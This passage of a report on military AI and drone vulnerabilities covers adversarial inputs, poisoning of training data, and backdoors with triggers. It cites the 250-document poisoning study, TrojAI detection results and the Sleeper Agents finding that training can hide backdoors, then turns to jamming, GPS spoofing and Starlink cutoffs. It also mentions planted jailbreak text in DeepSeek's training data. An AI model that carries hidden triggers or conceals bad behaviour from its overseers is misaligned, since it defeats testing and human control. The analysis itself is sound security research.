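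*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the think tank RAND, studied attacks meant to hide objects and found many of them infeasible to design and deploy, because they demand a lot of knowledge and rely on impractical ways of reaching the target. The report adds that tried-and-true alternatives exist. Netting and smoke, for instance, require no knowledge of the enemy's model. The knowledge requirement may have fallen since 2022, but the limits of distance and angle have not changed.

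### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons a model's training data long before any battle. For example, an enemy agent who joined the volunteers labelling Ukrainian drone footage could mark some tanks as lorries. The trained model would then recognise fewer tanks. Testing it on correctly labelled images that the agent never touched, like the separate set the Avengers team keeps, would probably reveal the drop. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack sabotage and consider it relatively easy to detect for the same reason.

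Careful poisoning is harder to spot in the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an early method called Poison Frogs. It altered a classifier's training images, but no single image looked suspicious or carried the wrong label, so a supervisor checking the volunteers' labels one by one would find no errors.

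Banerjee and Aarne cite one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 learned from, and this text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one person changed the model's behavior without any access to DeepSeek's computers, though the model was a chatbot and the attack only loosened its restrictions.

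### A backdoor that passes its tests

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a vehicle recogniser, with a yellow triangle as the trigger. The model identifies unmarked vehicles normally but labels any tank with the triangle as a civilian lorry. The army compares it with a clean model:

| Test | Clean model | Model with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, none with the trigger | 9,500 correct (95%) | 9,500 correct (95%) |
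| 10,000 images, 10 of them with the trigger by chance | about 9,500 correct (95%) | about 9,490 correct (94.9%) |
| 1,000 images of tanks, all with the trigger | about 950 correct (95%) | 0 correct (0%) |

Ordinary testing covers only the first row or, with some luck, the second. Even in the second row, nobody would notice the backdoor, because chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points between sets of 10,000 images. The third test exposes the backdoor immediately, but only someone who knows the trigger would think to run it. Collecting more ordinary images doesn't help unless the trigger happens to be common in them.

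The attacker, by contrast, can paint the triangle on its own tanks whenever it likes. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a backdoor of this kind could make an autonomous weapon avoid targets with a particular marking, but they give no example of one.

The first published backdoor of this type, BadNets, made a road-sign classifier misread signs that carried a small visual mark. According to Reese and colleagues, such backdoors could survive when engineers retrained the model for a new task. A drone maker that adapts a free model could therefore inherit a backdoor. In a later variant, the attacker mislabels training images that already contain some natural feature, such as a red car, without editing the images.

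However, natural triggers are less reliable than artificial ones. For a 2024 competition, researchers put 16 backdoors into one image classifier. Small added pictures, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, produced the planted error 92 to 98 percent of the time. Real objects in the scene, such as a fork or a chair, did so 18 to 43 percent of the time. Even 43 percent is too low for a tank crew to rely on for protection, but a commander with hundreds of marked vehicles might still lose noticeably fewer of them.

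### The 250-document study

Researchers usually assumed that an attacker poisoning a language model controlled some percentage of its training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that is more text than most attackers could plant, so poisoning one once seemed to require enormous effort. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

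The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, though some of the smaller models received half or double that amount instead. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained every combination three times, with different random starting points.

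The researchers then gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much more unpredictable the trigger made its output. On their scale, an increase of more than 50 means noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. At the older figure of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The extra clean text probably gave so little protection partly because it never contained the trigger, so nothing in it contradicted what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

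The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a purpose. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This experiment is closer to military practice, because armies often adapt an existing model with their own data. It suggests that adding clean data wouldn't protect them from poisoned examples.

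Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviours more useful to an attacker, such as quietly misreporting a unit's position, need more documents. They also did not check whether the backdoor survives the safety training that companies give a model before release, though in a separate experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They write that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and many current models are far larger, so the study does not show that a small number of documents can poison a language model "of any size", as Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest. It also tested only text models, so 250 is not an estimate of how many images would poison a drone's recogniser.

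### Looking for backdoors in finished models

A buyer who can't see the training data can still examine the model for backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI to find out how well this works. The programme ran from 2020, and in each round its testers gave research teams a mix of clean and backdoored models and asked them to identify the backdoored ones.

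The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion is slower and was arguably more successful. It searches for a patch or phrase that reliably turns one answer into another, much as an attacker searches for a deceptive input. If one small patch makes the model call nearly every tank a lorry, someone may have planted that behaviour.

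The teams' scores measure how often a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In two rounds on object detection, the task closest to a drone's, trigger inversion scored 0.96 and 0.93. It scored 1.00 on language models of about 7 billion parameters but only 0.71 on models that classify network traffic.

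Even a good detector may be hard to use when backdoors are rare. In one evaluation of object detectors, 290 of the 594 models had backdoors. Suppose instead that an army checks 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A detector that catches 90 percent of the bad models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones will flag 9 bad models and 99 good ones, and someone will have to investigate all 108.

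Some false alarms occur because clean models have similar weaknesses. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass, a shortcut like the one in Shaya's radar images. A detection team tested object detectors trained on clean data and found patches that changed the answer more than half the time. An enemy who finds such a patch can use it like a planted trigger, so even a false alarm about sabotage may identify a real weakness in the model.

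Detectors can also miss backdoors that work less reliably. The testers tried four language-model detectors that had scored 1.00 on models whose triggers succeeded less than 95 percent of the time. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly what guessing would achieve. Only 12 models met the conditions for this test, and in an earlier round with a different task, most detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who knows how detectors work might accept a less reliable trigger to improve the chance of escaping notice.

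The perfect scores on language models came from tests on backdoors with fixed trigger phrases. Reese and colleagues say that triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation make the traditional methods obsolete, and they call large language models a "security crisis". The programme did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem. In the best results the report gives for road-sign classifiers, the trigger's success rate fell to 7 percent and accuracy on clean images stayed at 96 percent or more, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was entirely free of the backdoor. Further training can even hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. The report describes a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which this sometimes happened because the training taught language models to recognise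 their triggers more precisely.

### SABER and the lack of field cases

TrojAI's teams studied models in isolation, but a model in a vehicle receives data from sensors and passes its output to other software. DARPA's SABER programme, announced in March 2025, is meant to test whole systems. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and that an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

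The plan has four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against ground vehicles, a similar period against drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar, the drones carry colour and thermal cameras, and the red team has to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA will give the red team different amounts of information about the system, which should help show how much RAND's knowledge requirement matters in practice.

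No results from the exercises appear to be public yet, and the latest news concerns contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work should continue into 2028.

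There appears to be no publicly documented case of a deceptive input, poisoned dataset or model backdoor defeating a weapon in service. DARPA's *SABER* page calls such attacks theoretical and says they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield systems remain, in its account, largely unknown. Inflatable tanks fool recognition models, but they also fool people and do not exploit a model's particular weaknesses.

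The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A drone that ignored a marked tank would seem to have made an ordinary mistake, and an army that discovered a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret. But armies in Ukraine recover many of each other's drones and publicise embarrassing finds, so if these attacks were common and effective, some evidence would probably have come out.

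### Are commercial models unfit for military use?

Some critics think the risk is unacceptable even without a known case. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Much of their paper concerns personal data that could help armies find and target people. Their security argument is separate and runs roughly as follows:

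1. Military and safety-critical systems need traceability, meaning a record of everything that went into them, so that the buyer can be sure nobody compromised any part.
2. Commercial foundation models learn from enormous collections of web text and from the ratings of many workers, and nobody can trace all of these to their origins.
3. An enemy can use the untraced sources to poison a model or plant a backdoor in it.
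4. Later fine-tuning and safety restrictions can't be relied on to undo the damage, because attackers keep finding ways around them.

They conclude that commercial models can't provide the security guarantees that military systems normally require, and that the military may need to keep its AI separate from them. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The Pentagon has since used commercial models in Maven anyway, first Claude and then ChatGPT and Grok.

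The 250-document study, published a year later, makes the claim about poisoning more plausible. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27 percent of a typical training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that poisoned their largest model.

Strong cyber defence is good protection when an attacker has to reach a classified fine-tuning dataset or the model file itself. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls it the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks of this kind. An intruder who gains that access may not bother with poisoning, since *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that an ordinary cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical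 than a mathematical one.

It is a weaker answer to poisoned web text, because anyone can publish a web page. The attacker must still get the trigger into the model's input later, which is difficult if the model reads only internal military documents. But Khlaaf and colleagues point out that one contractor, Primer, advertises software that writes targeting reports from public sources. An enemy could deliver a trigger to such a system in a social media post.

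Defenders can also reply that physical triggers are fragile for the same reasons as patches. Distance and weather can disrupt a trigger meant for a drone's camera, but a phrase in a report reaches a language model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The argument is therefore stronger for the small recognition models on drones than for the foundation models that Khlaaf and colleagues have in mind.

Another objection to military-only models is that they would share some of the same weaknesses, which Khlaaf and colleagues partly accept. They say that separate models would still be inaccurate and that an enemy who could observe their outputs might still extract data from them. Deceptive inputs would also still work, because they exploit the trained model, no matter who trained it. Separation would mainly reduce the risk from poisoned public data, and only if the army could vouch for its own labellers.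 It would probably also make the models much less capable, since foundation models get much of their capability from the breadth of their training text.

The demand for a guarantee is the most debatable part of the argument. Armies already use open-source software by contributors they can't identify, and the XZ Utils backdoor showed the danger. They accept the risk because they can inspect the code and limit what each program may do. Nobody can yet inspect a large model in the same way, so Khlaaf and colleagues are right that the two cases differ, but an army can still limit what a model may do. Missing records matter much more for a model that nominates targets than for one that summarises maintenance logs, and more still if the people who approve the targets have no other source to check them against.

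## Jamming, false signals and lost links

A drone with sound software and an untampered model still depends on radio signals. An enemy can jam, imitate or intercept them, and the crew can also lose them without enemy interference.

### What each link carries

The imagined drone has three links. The command link carries the operator's instructions. Matthew Corbett writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that when jamming cuts this link, the operator can no longer control the flight, the camera or any weapons. The drone's programming then determines what it does next.

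The video link carries pictures from the drone to its crew. If this link alone fails, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot can't see where it is going. Losing video is worst for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that pilots fly using video goggles, usually to crash them into a target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. The team's drones had no compass, satellite navigation or motion sensors, so the pilot steered by the picture, knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions.

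Drones receive satellite navigation signals but do not send any back. Without these signals, a small drone may be unable to hover in one place, and a long-range drone may drift off course. Losing them does not affect an FPV drone that has no satellite navigation receiver. Large drones such as the Reaper fly thousands of miles from their operators and need GPS, according to an article by Zachary Kallenborn for the Modern War Institute. They also need a communications satellite to relay commands and video beyond the horizon.

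Five things can go wrong with any of these links:

| What goes wrong | What the crew may notice | What encryption and authentication can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming: interference drowns the signal | Snow on the screen, or a drone that stops responding | Nothing, because a jammer doesn't need to understand the signal |
| Spoofing: the receiver accepts a false signal | Possibly nothing until the drone is off course | Let the receiver reject most forgeries |
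| Interception: an outsider also receives the signal | Nothing | Hide the contents, but not the transmitter's position |
| Takeover: an outsider's commands replace the crew's | A drone that flies somewhere else | Keep out anyone who lacks the key |
| Outage: equipment or a network fails | Much the same as with jamming | Nothing |

Encryption hides what a message contains, while authentication, such as MAVLink's signing, lets the receiver check who sent it. An attacker could take over a link that lacks authentication, such as PX4's unsigned connections.

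Crews can't always tell which of these has happened. Jajcay's team often lost contact with drones near the ground because a hill or building stood between them and the pilot. On a screen, that can look the same as jamming.

### How strong a jammer has to be

A transmitter that radiates power P equally in all directions spreads it over a sphere. At distance d the sphere's area is 4πd², so the power that reaches a receiver there is proportional to P/d². To compare a jammer with the operator, divide one received power by the other:

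jammer-to-signal ratio = (P_jammer / P_operator) × (d_operator / d_jammer)²

Both distances are measured to the drone, because it carries the command link's receiver. Suppose the operator transmits 1 watt from 5 km away, and a 10-watt jammer is 1 km from the drone. The ratio is (10/1) × (5/1)², or 250. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so 250 is about 24 decibels.

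The operator can recover much of this with spread-spectrum coding. The transmitter spreads each piece of the message over a wide band of frequencies, following a code that the drone also has. The drone uses the code to gather the message, while interference that doesn't follow the code stays spread out. If this makes the signal 100 times stronger relative to the interference, a gain of 20 decibels, the jammer is only 4 decibels ahead, or 2.5 times as strong. That may still be enough to break the link.

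If the crew moved up to 3 km from the drone, the ratio before coding would fall to 90, just under 20 decibels, and the link might hold. With the crew at 5 km, the jammer can match an uncoded signal from about 16 km away, but it must come within about 1.6 km to match a coded one. These figures assume open ground, identical simple antennas and a jammer that puts all its power into the right band. Hills, trees and directional antennas can change them greatly.

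Since a jammer's signal weakens with the square of distance, a small jammer close to the drone can do more than a large one further away. One watt at 200 metres gives a ratio of 625, or 28 decibels, compared with 24 decibels for the 10-watt jammer at 1 km. This is why the short-range portable jammers that Russian units put around valuable equipment can work. Russia has also begun fitting jammers to some of its long-range Shahed attack drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. An interceptor drone has to come close to its target, and the closer it comes, the more the jammer drowns out its operator's signal.

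The video link is harder to jam from the target's side because its receiver is with the crew. If the 10-watt jammer is 1 km beyond the drone, it is 6 km from the crew. With a 1-watt video transmitter, the ratio of jamming to video signal at the crew's receiver is 10 × (5/6)², about 7, or 8 decibels. The same 20-decibel coding gain would exceed that. The pilot may therefore still receive clear video of the target after the drone stops responding to commands.

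Satellite navigation is the easiest of the three to jam. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up and, with the focusing of their antennas, transmit the equivalent of roughly 500 watts. At the drone, the signal from a 10-watt jammer 10 km away is stronger than the satellite's by a factor of (10/500) × (20,000/10)², which is 80,000, or 49 decibels. The coding in the civilian GPS signal provides a gain of about 43 decibels, so even at that distance the jammer's signal is still about 6 decibels stronger.

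### Three early cases

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been recording live video from American Predator drones. They used a $26 program written to capture other people's satellite downloads, which worked because the video was unencrypted. American officials had known about this gap since the 1990s. The militants could see what the Americans were watching, but there was no evidence that they had controlled a drone.

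Many cheap drones in Ukraine later had the same weakness. A soldier who knew the frequency of an FPV drone's analogue video could tune a portable receiver to it and see where the drone was heading, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews. Newer digital links that hop between frequencies make this much harder. Transmissions over either kind of link can still give away the crew's position, so crews place their antennas and ground stations some distance away.

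In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a secret reconnaissance drone, and said it had sent the aircraft false GPS signals to make it land. American officials dismissed the claim and said the operators had lost control of the drone. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and each had an obvious motive for its account.

The attack Iran described is possible, though the military GPS signal is encrypted, which makes it much harder to forge than the civilian one. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal takes to arrive. The signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false signal that arrives a microsecond late makes the satellite seem about 300 metres further away. A spoofer who adjusts the apparent distances to several satellites together can make the receiver calculate almost any position.

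Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this in June 2012 at White Sands, New Mexico, on a small civilian helicopter drone that used satellite navigation to hover. With the owner's permission, they sent false signals from several hundred metres away that made the drone calculate that it was rising. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot took over before the drone hit the ground. The autopilot worked correctly throughout but could not detect that its position was false.

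The test showed that someone could steer a drone with forged civilian signals, but it did not establish what had happened in Iran. It was also done with the owner's cooperation, against a known target in open desert. Later research still treats such attacks as realistic. *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones* (Best, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) includes spoofing a hovering drone among its examples of what attackers can already do.

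Kallenborn argues from the RQ-170 case that jamming the command link is less effective against drones that navigate for themselves, because they need fewer commands. But false signals can be more effective if those drones rely on GPS to navigate, because no pilot is steering them by sight.

### How many drones jamming stops

Jamming is the most common defence against drones. Early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, Kallenborn wrote that more than 70 percent of counter-drone systems included it as a standard feature. Figures on how well jamming works are much harder to find, and most come from people with a stake in the answer.

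Jajcay's figures are among the most useful because they separate the causes of failure. During 2024 and 2025, enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers, switched on without warning, accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 percent. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit its target and exploded. If the categories don't overlap, jamming and interference caused about 65 percent of the failures.

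These numbers also allow a rough estimate of what jamming costs. About 68 percent of the sorties that escaped radio trouble succeeded (43 in 63). At Jajcay's estimate of $500 a sortie, a hit cost about $1,160. It would have cost about $730 if the drones lost to radio trouble had done as well as the rest. That difference is substantial, but an army that builds millions of drones a year can afford it. Jamming affects some missions much more than the average suggests. Jajcay found that FPV flights became effectively impossible where enemy jammers were switched on.

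The figures come from one team flying cheap drones with analogue radios in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly working, which raised the losses. But the 31 percent excludes missions that the team declined because of interference, weather or technical faults. With those included, the success rate was only 20 to 30 percent.

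Robert Brovdi, then the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave a similar range of 20 to 40 percent for FPV drones on both sides in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. He said jamming stopped "a significant percentage" but also listed faulty electronics, early explosions and rifle fire as causes of failure.

Ukraine's own jammers do better still, according to Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces. He says in Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems* that they stop more than half of Russian aerial targets. He gives no data or period, and it is not clear whether a drone that misses its target "by a significant margin" counts as stopped. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, earlier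 estimated the share at 45 percent over two months.

One large attack allows a rough check. Russia launched 1,567 attack drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, and Ukraine's air force said it shot down or suppressed 1,473 of them, or 94 percent, without giving separate figures for the two. An adviser to the defence minister credited interceptor drones with about 30 percent, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. If jamming stopped more than half, missiles, guns and everything else stopped less than 14 percent. That is possible but seems low, though Skoretskyi may have had a different mix of drones in mind.

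Some units publish counts instead of percentages. Ukraine's 413th Regiment reported suppressing 696 Russian drones in 19 days, including 646 FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. That is about 37 a day, but calculating a success rate would also require the number that got through.

Judging by these figures, jamming probably stops between a third and a half of the radio-controlled drones that encounter it, though the share varies widely from week to week. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* found that electronic warfare, GPS spoofing and other defences had made drones in Ukraine less effective since late summer 2024. Since then, both armies have worked hard to escape jamming.

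### New frequencies and relays

The simplest way to escape jamming is to change frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones in Ukraine used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that by 2025 they used frequencies from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200. If a link needs 9 megahertz and a jammer spreads its power evenly over the 900 megahertz between 300 and 1,200, only a hundredth of that power falls on the link. This weakens the jamming by 20 decibels, as much as the coding did in the earlier example. An army can respond with more jammers or with ones that first find the frequency in use, but Molloy found that jamming coverage along the front still had persistent gaps.

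Drones that use a new frequency can have serious effects before the other side adapts. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) cites a Ukrainian soldier's account of a Russian operation near Pokrovsk in 2024. Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators whose drones used a frequency that Ukrainian countermeasures did not cover, and several villages fell before the defenders adapted. The Russians had also picked a weaker unit to attack, so the frequency was probably not the only reason the villages fell.

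Relays help by shortening the distance between the drone and the transmitter it listens to. If a second drone repeats the operator's signal at 1 watt from 1 km away, the 10-watt jammer's advantage falls from 24 decibels to 10, and the 20-decibel coding gain is enough to overcome it. The relay also needs a working link to the crew, but it can stay higher and further from the jammer. Some drones now carry Ukrainian SIM cards instead of using a dedicated radio link, so their pilots can control them through the mobile phone network.

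### Fibre-optic drones

Another solution is to do without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it, which carries commands and video as light. Jammers have no effect on it, and it gives off no radio signal that would reveal its crew. It can also fly down stairwells and through tunnels where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented Russian drones of this type on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian forces copied them within a week. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy it had built its first in 2022, when the problem was the price of cable, $1,000 for 500 metres. By January 2026 a typical range was 15 to 25 km. Reports since then describe flights of 40 to 50 km, and Russia is reportedly trying to reach 65 km.

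The cable adds weight, catches on branches and can tangle if the drone turns back or circles. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian fibre-optic drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Several operators Jajcay spoke to resisted using fibre-optic drones.

Cost may be a bigger limit. According to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable rose from around $300 to around $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Russia depends more on cable-guided drones and has suffered more from the price rise. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers, so avoiding jamming this way makes them dependent on a vulnerable supply chain.

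Fibre-optic drones also help radio-controlled ones by destroying jammers, which the enemy can locate by their powerful signals. A soldier told Molloy that Ukrainian crews often send one drone to destroy the jamming station before the other FPV drones follow. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes Russian units systematically locating Ukrainian jammers and hitting them with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. A crew that switches its jammer on only briefly is harder to find but leaves longer gaps in its protection.

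### Navigation without satellites

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can estimate its position from its own acceleration, but small measurement errors quickly add up. A steady error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate off by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

A camera can correct the drift. Besides matching its view with stored maps, a drone can build its own map as it flies and work out its movement from how landmarks shift in the picture. Corbett compares this to the way soldiers learn to navigate on foot from known points in the landscape. The drone needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam or spoof. But fog, darkness or fresh snow can hide the landmarks, so the method is vulnerable to the same conditions that cause recognition models to fail.

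Last-mile guidance also helps against jamming, because the drone is closest to the enemy's jammers in the final seconds. Strike drones such as the American-designed Hornet, which can fly up to 200 km, home in on their targets semi-autonomously. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, describes them as much more resistant to jamming.

### Boats that lost contact without an enemy

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, went down around the world. About two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour while their operators could not connect to them. This account comes from Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on internal Navy documents.

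There had been connection problems before the August outage. In April 2025 the Navy tested several unmanned boats and flying drones together, and controlling them all used so much data that Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection. The Navy wrote in its safety report that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". In the weeks before the outage, intermittent connection problems disrupted another series of tests, and their cause was not immediately clear.

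A network that works perfectly with one boat may fail with ten, so testing a single boat would not be enough to find the limit. If each boat sends 5 megabits of video a second and the connection carries 30, six boats fill it and a seventh degrades the picture for all of them. These numbers are illustrative because the Navy has not published its own.

The Navy lost an hour of testing to the outage. In a war, an hour could be long enough for an enemy to find and sink drifting boats. But the enemy would need to be ready at the right moment, without being able to plan for an outage it did not cause.

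### When the supplier controls the connection

A satellite company can also cut off a user deliberately. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops during their 2022 counteroffensive against Russia. SpaceX disputed the report. In a separate incident in 2022, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea, where there was no existing service, for a Ukrainian naval drone attack.

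On 1 February 2026 SpaceX used the same power against Russia, blocking Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply routes at longer ranges, but was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front. Russia began looking for alternatives to Starlink. Since late 2025 it had also been communicating with drones at long range through mesh networks, in which drones and ground stations pass messages to one another.

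The block works through a whitelist of terminals that may connect. Ukraine registers its terminals with the state, and Starlink restricts service by location in and around the country, so a captured terminal is less useful to Russia. Janes reported from a conference in June 2026 that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, credited personal cooperation with Musk for the arrangement.

Rob Lee, who studies the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's near-total loss of Starlink was game changing. The loss coincided with better Ukrainian tactics and Russian mistakes in expanding its drone force, so its separate effect is hard to measure. But SpaceX had used its user records to cut one kind of link across a whole front, which Russian and Ukrainian jammers had rarely managed against each other. The decision favoured Ukraine, but any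 army that depends on the network has to consider that a later decision might go against it.

### Is a large constellation safer?

Supporters of Starlink reply that it is much harder for an enemy to disable than the networks it replaced. Lee calls it almost impossible to jam, and its low orbit is probably part of the reason. Traditional communications satellites orbit at about 36,000 km, while most Starlink satellites orbit at about 550 km. At equal power, a signal from the lower orbit arrives about 4,300 times stronger ((36,000/550)², or 36 decibels). Starlink terminals also focus on the satellite they are using and switch to another every few minutes, so a jammer on the ground reaches them mostly from the side, where they are least sensitive.

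A network with more satellites is also harder to disable. An enemy that destroys one satellite in a network of five removes a fifth of it, but Starlink has close to 10,000, so losing a few would hardly matter.

Spare satellites protect against the loss of satellites one at a time, but not against a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause stops many units together. Thousands of spares did not prevent the August 2025 outage, which affected millions of users at once. Spares also don't protect users against the decisions of the company that runs the constellation. The constellation makes deliberate attack much harder, but it leaves users more exposed to that company.

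Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, considers this a worthwhile trade-off because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. His argument is persuasive if the alternative is no connection at all. Clayton Swope of CSIS notes that without Starlink the US government would have no access to a global network of satellites in low orbit.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems". A second link with enough capacity would have helped the boats in August, provided it did not depend on Starlink. But in April the Navy's safety report had also found problems with the Silvus radios and the Viasat network system in the same tests.

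## Human control when communications fail or are falsified

Critics of military AI argue that an enemy who attacks a weapon's communications also attacks human control over it. The argument runs as follows:

1. To control a weapon during a mission, a person needs accurate, timely information and a working channel for orders.
2. An enemy can block or falsify the information, the orders or both.
3. An enemy can therefore take away any control that depends on the link.

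The conclusion follows from the premises, and drone crews in Ukraine know from experience that an enemy can cut the link. But people also control a weapon before launch, when they decide whether, where and against what to use it, and jamming can't undo those decisions. Critics who say that a weapon without a link is out of human control must also show that people control a weapon only while they are in contact with it.

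### Losses the crew notices and losses it doesn't

When a jammer cuts the video, the pilot sees snow on the screen and knows something is wrong. The crew can warn nearby troops, send another drone or hold back the next strike. If an attacker falsifies the video instead, the crew has no reason to do any of this, and a later inquiry would still find that a human was in the loop at every step.

Suppose an enemy uses a captured phone to report a tank beside a farmhouse, and the report appears on the command network's map. A crew sends a drone to look, which gives them a chance to discover the lie. But if the enemy has also put an inflatable tank there, the drone's video will appear to confirm the false report.

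False information can also come from the drone itself. In the University of Texas test, forged satellite signals made a helicopter drone miscalculate its height, so a crew relying on its reported height would not have known it was sinking. Signing the drone's messages would not have helped, because the drone would have signed and sent the wrong height.

An attacker who can send false commands to a drone can divert it, but the crew will soon notice unfamiliar ground on the screen. To hide the diversion, the attacker also has to replace the video with something plausible, which is much harder than jamming one link.

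There is much stronger public evidence of routine jamming, which crews notice, than of routine deception. Enemy jamming regularly brought down the drones of Jajcay's team, while the Texas forgery was only a test. The crew of the Vincennes may have acted on false information, but no enemy supplied it. The public record probably understates successful deception, because it leaves fewer traces.

The drone also has to detect that it has lost contact with its crew. Typically, the ground station sends a short message at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the drone switches to its link-loss behaviour, which is the set of actions programmed for flying without an operator. Its programmers have to choose how long it waits before switching. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres during a five-second wait, but with a half-second wait it may switch whenever it passes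 behind a building. An attacker who can forge the regular message can prevent the switch, and the drone then keeps following its last instruction with nobody in control.

### What the drone does next

Designers have four main options, and an enemy who learns which one they chose can trigger it deliberately:

| Link-loss behaviour | Usefulness | Danger | What an enemy gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|
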